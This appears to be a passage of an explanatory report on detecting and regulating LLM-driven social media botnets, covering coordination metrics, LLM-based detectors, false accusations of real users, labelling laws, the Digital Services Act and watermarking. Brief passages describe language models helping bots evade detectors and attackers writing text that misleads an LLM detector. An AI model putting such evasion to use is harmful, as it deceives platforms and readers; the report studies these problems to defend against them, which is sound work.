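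Active accounts also have more in common simply because they post more. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, correct for this by dividing the number of matching pairs of posts by the square root of the product of the two accounts' post counts. Suppose two bots with 40 posts each have 12 matching pairs about the mayor, and two news outlets with 1,000 posts each have 60:

Bots: 12 / √(40 × 40) = 0.30

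News outlets: 60 / √(1,000 × 1,000) = 0.06

The news outlets have more matches, but the bots share a much larger part of what they post. Antonakaki and Ioannidis then add up each account's five strongest links. A bot with five links of 0.30 would score 1.5. In one week of their real data, half the accounts scored below 0.14 and 90% scored below 0.44.

The researchers' data came from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They had a language model write fictional campaigns, which they added to saved copies of the data without posting anything. This way, they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign.

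Searching for identical text found every campaign whose channels posted copied text, but did no better than chance once each channel used its own wording. Searching for simultaneous posts or shared links worked only when a campaign had them. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It found every campaign in which each channel posted the message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

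Campaigns that pushed their message only once a day were much harder to find. Each had only ten channels among nearly 200, and a list of the ten most suspicious channels would have contained at most one of them on average, even though the AUC was 0.94 for one campaign and 0.87 for another. To catch eight of the ten channels in the harder case, the detector also had to flag about 17% of the ordinary channels, or roughly 30.

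Other connections between a botnet's accounts may last longer than similarities in their posts. The accounts may follow one another, share a server or have consecutive creation dates. On Chirper, where every account is an AI agent, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* found unusually many accounts with about 10 to 25 connections in the follow network. The agents' posts also became easier to tell from human ones over time, but bots that operate among people may develop differently.

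#### When real people look like a botnet

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that coordinated patterns don't always come from manipulation. If 300 fans of a singer agree to post at eight o'clock with the same hashtag and a link to an online vote, their posts will match in text, links and timing more closely than ordinary activity would explain. Protesters who share a petition will look much the same. A detector would be right to identify both groups as coordinated, even though neither need be manipulative.

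Investigators can look at when the accounts were created and what else they do. Fans of one singer probably joined the platform in different years, follow different friends and disagree about football. Fifty accounts that one operator created in March may do little outside the campaign. These signs can mislead, because a protest may attract people who open their first account that week to take part.

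In the Telegram experiment, the detectors' mistakes affected some political groups more than others. For the hardest campaign, one detector flagged 27% of ordinary channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli channels. Another detector, which compared wording, flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. The percentages for Israeli channels are rough because there were only eight of them. The channels that looked coordinated were often ones that relayed the same sources.

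Antonakaki and Ioannidis also simulated a version of Telegram in which language models ran most of the ordinary channels. By the same measure, these channels' posts were about 40 times as alike as real channels' posts, and every detector failed. The simulation exaggerates the problem because real people are more varied. But if more people use similar models to write their posts, campaigns may become harder to distinguish from everyone else. Some ordinary channels in the simulation also picked up the campaign's claims, and the detector flagged several of them as members of the campaign.

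### Language models as detectors

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, were early to use language models as bot detectors. They used separate models to assess an account's profile, posts and follow relationships, then combined the results by vote. ChatGPT did poorly when it was only shown examples, but after further training on 1,000 labelled accounts, it beat the best earlier detectors by 2.6% on one dataset and 9.1% on the other. They also found that language models can help bots evade detection, reducing existing detectors' performance by up to 29.6%.

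Even with the 9.1% gain, the detector misclassified nearly one in four accounts in that dataset. Both datasets date from 2022 or earlier, so they show little about how well language models recognise bots that use language models.

Newer systems use language models to make different datasets comparable. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a DeepSeek model to summarise each account's posts by theme, mood, style and purpose. They trained a detector on 13 older datasets, penalising it for learning features that merely reveal which dataset an account came from. It outperformed competing methods on two later datasets not used in training.

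But a detector built on a language model has to read what suspected bots write, which creates a new weakness. Wei and colleagues describe how an attacker can write text that misleads the model checking it, and warn that researchers have studied this problem much less than how language models can help attackers or defenders.

Combining people's reports with software predictions can detect bots better than either does alone. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) found this using data from a five-day experiment on a private social network with 80 bots, which had learned by trial and error when to post, follow or stay quiet. However, only 86 people took an active part, and native English speakers did far better than the others, with an F1 score of 0.52 compared with 0.15.

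### Do benchmark scores carry over to live platforms?

Published scores usually reflect how well a detector works on its own dataset more than how well it would work on a live platform. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested a detector that scored 0.999 on the collection it was trained on but 0.62 on single tweets from Fox8-23.

Fox8-23 is becoming a poor test of detectors because its bots date from early 2023 and revealed themselves as bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues, who include Menczer, one of the researchers who found fox8, warn that detectors that do well on it may struggle with today's bots. In their data, messages from the larger of two language models were harder to detect, so a detector may need new training data whenever operators change models.

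Labeling accounts as bots or humans is another problem. If researchers use accounts removed by a platform as their examples of bots, they mostly get the kinds of bots that the platform already knows how to find. Bots that the platform missed may be labeled as human, so a new detector can be marked wrong for correctly flagging them.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that comparing bots with randomly chosen users makes detectors look better than they are, because most people post far less than bots. It suggests using people who post as often as bots do, and testing detectors on later events and other platforms. A volunteer who posts about lost dogs 80 times a day would be a suitable human account for the comparison.

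Such tests need recent data, which platforms have made harder to get. Researchers may have the posts but not the follow lists or account histories, so they have to rely on text even when other evidence would be better.

### What outsiders, platforms and AI companies can see

Whether anyone detects a botnet depends partly on which records they have:

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
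| Outside researchers | Public posts, profiles and times, and sometimes who follows whom | Logins, devices, private messages and requests to AI models |
| Social media platforms | All of that on their own site, plus phone numbers, internet addresses and who viewed each post | What wrote the text, or what the operator does on other sites |
| AI companies | Their customers' requests, the model's answers and payment details | Which answers went online, who read them, and anything written on a private copy of a model |

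A platform may therefore be able to catch 1,000 accounts that log in from one server even if no two of their posts are alike. An outsider who sees only the posts may find nothing. An AI company might notice a customer who asks for 50 political comments in different voices, but not know whether he posts them. Companies sometimes find more when they share what they know, as in some of the campaigns described earlier.

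Outsiders could help measure how often platforms make mistakes, but they rarely have the records to do it. If a platform says it removed 10,000 bots, researchers usually can't check how many of those accounts were run by people.

### False accusations

TRACE-Bot's published scores on Fox8-23 imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of the 228 people in the test as bots. At that rate, it would flag about 17,500 of every million genuine users. Those users might lose their accounts, much of their audience, or their credibility with other users.

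The errors may also repeatedly affect the same people. Janga and Zhan cite research in which detectors misclassified writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, and a 2026 comparison in which 13 detectors' error rates on human text ranged from 0% to 100%. Suppose a refugee opens an account to join a protest and uses a language model to correct her English. Her account is new, her text looks machine-written, and she posts at the same time as hundreds of others. Three detectors, one each for account age, text and timing, might all flag her. Their agreement would look like strong evidence, even though each signal has an innocent explanation.

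If a platform then uses her account as an example of a bot to train its next detector, that detector can make the same mistake about people like her. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that training on a detector's own guesses could suppress legitimate minority voices.

Janga and Zhan recommend against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that their models shouldn't trigger automatic bans and that a person should review any punishment. But reviewers also make mistakes. In studies cited by La Gatta and colleagues, typically fewer than half of the accounts that people identified as bots really were bots. A reviewer who sees only the refugee's posts could easily make the same mistake as the software. Seeing her login records too would give the reviewer a better chance of clearing her.

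## What can platforms and laws do about malicious bots?

Even if a platform can't reliably tell bots from people, it can make bots more expensive to run and less rewarding. Schroeder and colleagues consider this the realistic aim of technical defences, since operators will adapt to any detector. Platforms, lawmakers and AI companies can act when an operator opens accounts, when the operator presents them to readers, when the platform ranks or pays for their engagement, and when a language model writes their posts.

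### Checks on new accounts

Platforms often require phone verification, but a bot operator can pass X's check for about ten cents. Japan requires photo ID for SIM cards, which helps make Japanese numbers more expensive, but an operator whose bots post on X can use numbers from a cheaper country.

A platform could itself ask users for photo ID. This would stop an operator who has only a box of SIM cards, but it would also give the platform a list linking accounts to names. A court order, a dishonest employee or a hacker could then expose a dissident who criticises her government under a pseudonym. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this danger and add that millions of people online have no identification.

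Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to avoid such a list. In a typical design, an issuer checks once that an applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential. When she joins a platform, her phone sends a cryptographic proof that her credential is valid and a code unique to her on that platform. The platform can refuse a second account with the same code, but it doesn't learn her name, and other platforms receive different codes.

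This answers much of the anonymity objection, but people without documents may still be unable to get a credential. If the issuer scans faces or irises instead, it collects data that people can't change after a leak. Operators can hijack verified accounts or rent credentials from real people. Suppose people rent out their credentials for $5 each and a platform allows ten accounts per person, as X does now. An operator would need 100 people and $500 to run 1,000 accounts, compared with $100 to verify them by phone. If the platform allowed only one account per person, the operator would need 1,000 people and $5,000, but honest users would lose their second accounts.

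Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating verification periodically to catch hijacked accounts, and letting verified people post anonymously. They consider stronger verification of this kind among the most promising defences, but they cite no trial on a real platform.

They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $1,000 a month, about six times what the text of their replies cost in the earlier example. A government could easily afford that, and the fee would exclude some honest users because they can't pay online.

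Platforms can also limit what software does once an account exists, by charging for the API or capping the number of posts. Twitter's API charges in 2023 drove away many joke bots and researchers, but an operator can avoid the API by automating a browser. A limit of 50 posts a day wouldn't affect the botnet in the cost example, which sends only 20 replies a day from each account, but it would stop a volunteer from posting about lost dogs 80 times a day. A cap on uninvited replies alone would restrict the botnet more and the volunteer less.

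### Laws that require a label

California passed an early law on bots, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018). It took effect on 1 July 2019, according to *I Am Robot*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Perkins Coie. The law's main rule, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, forbids people to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. The rule applies only if the operator intends to deceive that person about the content of the message and is trying to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses that the account is a bot isn't liable.

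California's bot law binds whoever uses the bot, not the platform. It counts an account as a bot only if all or nearly all of its activity is automated, which may leave out cyborg accounts. It also wouldn't cover harassment unrelated to a sale or a vote. Section 17941 sets no penalty, so prosecutors would have to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Public cases against bot operators are hard to find. The California Legislature's *CA AB410* (2025), a bill to amend the law, passed the state Assembly, but a Senate committee kept it from advancing in August 2025.

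Germany's rule is broader because it doesn't depend on what the operator intends. Under *§ 18 Informationspflichten und Auskunftsrechte* of the Medienstaatsvertrag (MStV), a media treaty between the German states, account operators on social networks must label posts and messages that a program creates automatically, if the account looks like one meant for a person. The label has to appear beside or before each post. Automatically sending prepared text counts as creating it, so read literally, the duty could cover the woman who writes ten posts on Sunday and has a scheduling tool publish them.

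The MStV's *§ 93 Transparenz* also requires social networks to see to it that these labels appear. Its *§ 115 Ordnungswidrigkeiten* lets state media authorities fine operators and networks up to €500,000. Published fines for unlabelled bots are hard to find here too, and the rules make enforcement difficult. The authorities have six months to pursue a violation, so they would be too late to fine an operator identified in October whose bots had stopped posting in March. They also have limited power over platforms based elsewhere in the EU, because EU law generally leaves regulation to the platform's home country, which is Ireland for Meta, TikTok and X.

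In *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Gutachten „Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt“*, their recommendations to the media authorities' supervisory boards, Busch and Oster (2026) criticise the networks' duty as too imprecise. The duty includes no procedure for reporting suspicious accounts, or for complaints by people whose posts a network wrongly flags or blocks. The Senat von Berlin's draft treaty, *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), would triple the maximum fine to €1.5 million and extend the six-month period to 24 months, but leave the labelling duty unchanged. The states planned to sign it by January 2027.

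### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed other parts of the Act but kept this date, with one exception. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains that generative AI systems already in use had until 2 December 2026 to start adding machine-readable marks to their output.

The duty most relevant to bots falls on providers, the people or organisations that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. They must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems covered. Neither a notice in the terms and conditions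 nor a hidden watermark is enough. An operator who builds an LLM-driven bot may count as its provider even if another company made the model.

Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, have a separate duty to label deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity are exempt, even if they post a deepfake on social media. Platforms that only host such posts aren't deployers either.

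The guidelines also exempt AI undercover agents that the law authorises for criminal investigations, and systems that researchers build and use only for science. The University of Zurich's bots might therefore not have needed a label under Article 50, although the exemption doesn't override research ethics.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and national authorities do most of the enforcement. By December 2026 the rules had applied for only four months, too short a time to build much of an enforcement record. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) cites a September test in which only some AI companies offered detection tools to the public, as the rules require.

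California, Germany and the EU would require labels on different accounts:

| Account | California | Germany | EU, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-driven bot that poses as a nurse and lies to voters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scripted bot that does the same with fixed replies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fake accounts that only repost | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| Person who reviews AI-written replies and pastes them in | No | No | Usually not |
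| Scheduled posts on a real person's account | No | Possibly | No |

A rule about AI conversations leaves an important gap because it hardly affects reposting accounts. These accounts can make a post look popular without writing anything or answering anyone.

### Why labels mostly bind honest operators

Labelling rules are easier to enforce against a company that forgets to label its customer-service bot than against someone running 1,000 fake accounts. The regulator knows who the company is, but would first have to identify the operator of the fake accounts, who has already decided to deceive people. If the operator works for a foreign government, that government is unlikely to help collect a fine. Article 50 applies to foreign deployers who foresee that people in the EU will see their output, but it is difficult to enforce against someone in Tehran or St Petersburg.

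Labels could help a malicious operator who leaves them off his bots. If readers get used to seeing labels on bots, they may assume that an account without one belongs to a person.

Still, the law can reach some covert operators. The advertising agency behind the 70 false news sites was French, and freelancers in France and Spain ran one of the networks that Meta removed. Contractors like these have businesses to lose, so the risk of a fine may persuade them to turn down the work. Rules that require bots to be labelled also let a platform act against an unlabelled bot without deciding whether its posts are true.

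### Free speech and anonymity

Labelling laws face a serious objection in the United States because they make people add words to what they publish. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the right to hand out anonymous political leaflets. California's law is easier to defend than a general ban on hidden bots because it covers only deliberate deception to influence a sale or a vote, and because operators have to disclose only that the account is a bot, not their names.

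The European Commission's guidelines go further for AI agents, which should disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. Disclosing whom an agent acts for is sensible when it negotiates a contract, but would expose a dissident whose agent publishes her essays and answers her readers. Courts might not require this second disclosure, because Article 50 itself requires only that people learn they are interacting with AI.

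Enforcement can also threaten anonymity. Someone accused of running an unlabelled bot may have to prove that she is a person, and the easiest way is to reveal her identity. A personhood credential, if she could get one, would let her prove it without giving her name.

### Discounting suspicious engagement

A platform can reduce the influence of suspected bots without the operator's cooperation. For example, it could estimate the probability p that a repost is fake and count the repost as 1 − p. If it gives each of the 1,000 accounts reposting the mayor story a probability of 0.9, their reposts count as 100. But if it gives each of 200 real protesters a probability of 0.3 because they all joined recently and post at the same time, their reposts count as only 140.

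This is a milder mistake than banning the protesters. An operator also learns less from discounting than from a ban, because he may not realise the platform has caught him. But honest users can't appeal against a penalty they don't know about. X's test page, which shows some users whether its systems have labelled their account or posts, partly addresses this. There is little public evidence of how well discounting works, since X hasn't published how much it discounts suspected fake reposts.

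Schroeder and colleagues warn that platforms could overcorrect. If AI-written posts fill feeds, ranking algorithms and readers may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and fame. Celebrities and politicians would then gain attention at the expense of ordinary people. A city hall clerk with real evidence about the mayor might find it harder to reach anyone.

#### The Digital Services Act

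The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must assess at least once a year how their services create systemic risks, such as harm to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must consider how people could use fake accounts and automation to manipulate their services. These duties depend on a platform's size, so they apply even if nobody has found a particular botnet. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

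The European Commission has enforced the DSA, though not always over bots. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough about coordinated manipulation of its recommendations during Romania's presidential election. A year later it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because X let anyone buy a "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check and restricted researchers' access to public data. In 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which brings stricter duties to reduce risks, according to EU DisinfoLab.

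Busch and Oster think the DSA still protects platforms too much from liability for what users post. More liability would give platforms a stronger reason to remove bots, but also a reason to remove any account that looked suspicious, since they could be liable for a bot they missed but would lose little by banning a real person.

### Cutting off the money

Some platforms pay users a share of advertising revenue. Suppose one pays $0.50 per 1,000 views. An operator whose 1,000 bots each view 100 of his posts a day would earn $50 a day, about nine times what their replies cost in the earlier example. If the platform paid only for views by people, the bots' views would earn him nothing.

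Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms discount fake engagement when they share revenue, and pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread. A rival could exploit this by sending bots to an honest video maker's channel to get her payments stopped, but the platform can prevent that by withholding payment only for the fake views. Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to publish audited figures on bot traffic, which would help advertisers avoid paying to reach bots.

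The firms that state propaganda offices hire need customers, even though the offices themselves don't need advertising revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore prioritize disrupting the market for fake engagement and hired campaigns. They would apply the rules to political parties, officeholders and their contractors as well as to foreigners.

Platforms may not want to do all this. Fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users often can't tell sophisticated bots from people, so they don't know when to leave. But platforms would lose money if bots drove too many users away. Schroeder and colleagues therefore expect them to limit manipulation to what users will tolerate rather than try to eliminate it. The researchers suggest removing noncompliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets, which would cost those platforms far more than a small fine.

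### What model providers can do

AI companies can ban operators and share what they learn. Anthropic banned the operator of the French false news sites before the sites had built a genuine audience, and Meta found a Russian network's accounts after OpenAI shared information. But one operator can use many accounts, as the operator in Bangladesh did with 29 Claude accounts, and nobody can ban someone from using an open-weight model they run privately.

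To find bot operators, a company has to monitor its customers' requests, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. A novelist who asks for a troll's dialogue could lose her account. Companies can reduce privacy harm by sharing web domains and account names rather than whole conversations, and can reduce wrongful bans by having a person review them.

They can also mark the text itself. EU DisinfoLab reports that Anthropic plans to put patterns based on a secret key into Claude's text to comply with Article 50. The blogger John Gruber called this "a perversion of writing", and critics worry that the patterns could make the prose worse and lead detectors to flag human-written text.

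Short replies make watermarks less useful against bots. In one common design, a secret key divides words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Suppose people use favoured words 50% of the time and the model uses them 70% of the time. If a detector flags 20-word replies with at least 16 favoured words, it catches about 24% of the watermarked replies and wrongly flags 0.6% of human ones. With 200 words and a threshold of 117, it catches nearly all the watermarked texts and wrongly flags about 1% of human ones. A platform could combine an account's replies to get enough words, but this would also flag people who had used Claude to correct their English.

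### Audits, warnings and a shared observatory

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor live traffic continuously for coordination unlikely to arise by chance. They don't trust platforms to do this voluntarily, so they propose legal mandates and public audits. Platforms would also have to promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and give people a way to challenge mistakes.

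An audit could measure how often those mistakes occur. Suppose auditors examine 500 randomly chosen accounts that a platform has removed as bots, and find that people ran 25 of them. The true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. If the platform removed 100,000 accounts a day, 3,000 to 7,000 of them would belong to people. The auditors would need login records as well as posts.

Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" for users that label posts likely to come from a swarm, briefly explain why, and let people hide them. The software could score posts on users' own devices, so the platform wouldn't need to know which posts they hide. Users could also share anonymous reports to warn others early. But a swarm could submit false reports about its opponents and mark its own posts as trustworthy, much as operators already abuse platforms' reporting systems.

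They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports. It could combine a platform's login records, an AI company's account data and a whistleblower's documents. A single investigator usually doesn't have all three. Regulators could use the reports to support fines or sanctions, but the observatory wouldn't impose penalties. To protect users, it would collect only narrowly defined data, which approved researchers could work with in secure systems.

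Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could misuse badly designed mandates by punishing platforms selectively or enforcing the rules through biased judgements. The rules could also hold back decentralised networks such as Mastodon, where a volunteer who runs a small server could hardly afford the monitoring that Meta can. Many politicians also have reasons not to pass such rules. Schroeder and colleagues point out that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and may not want to restrict technology that helps their own campaigns.
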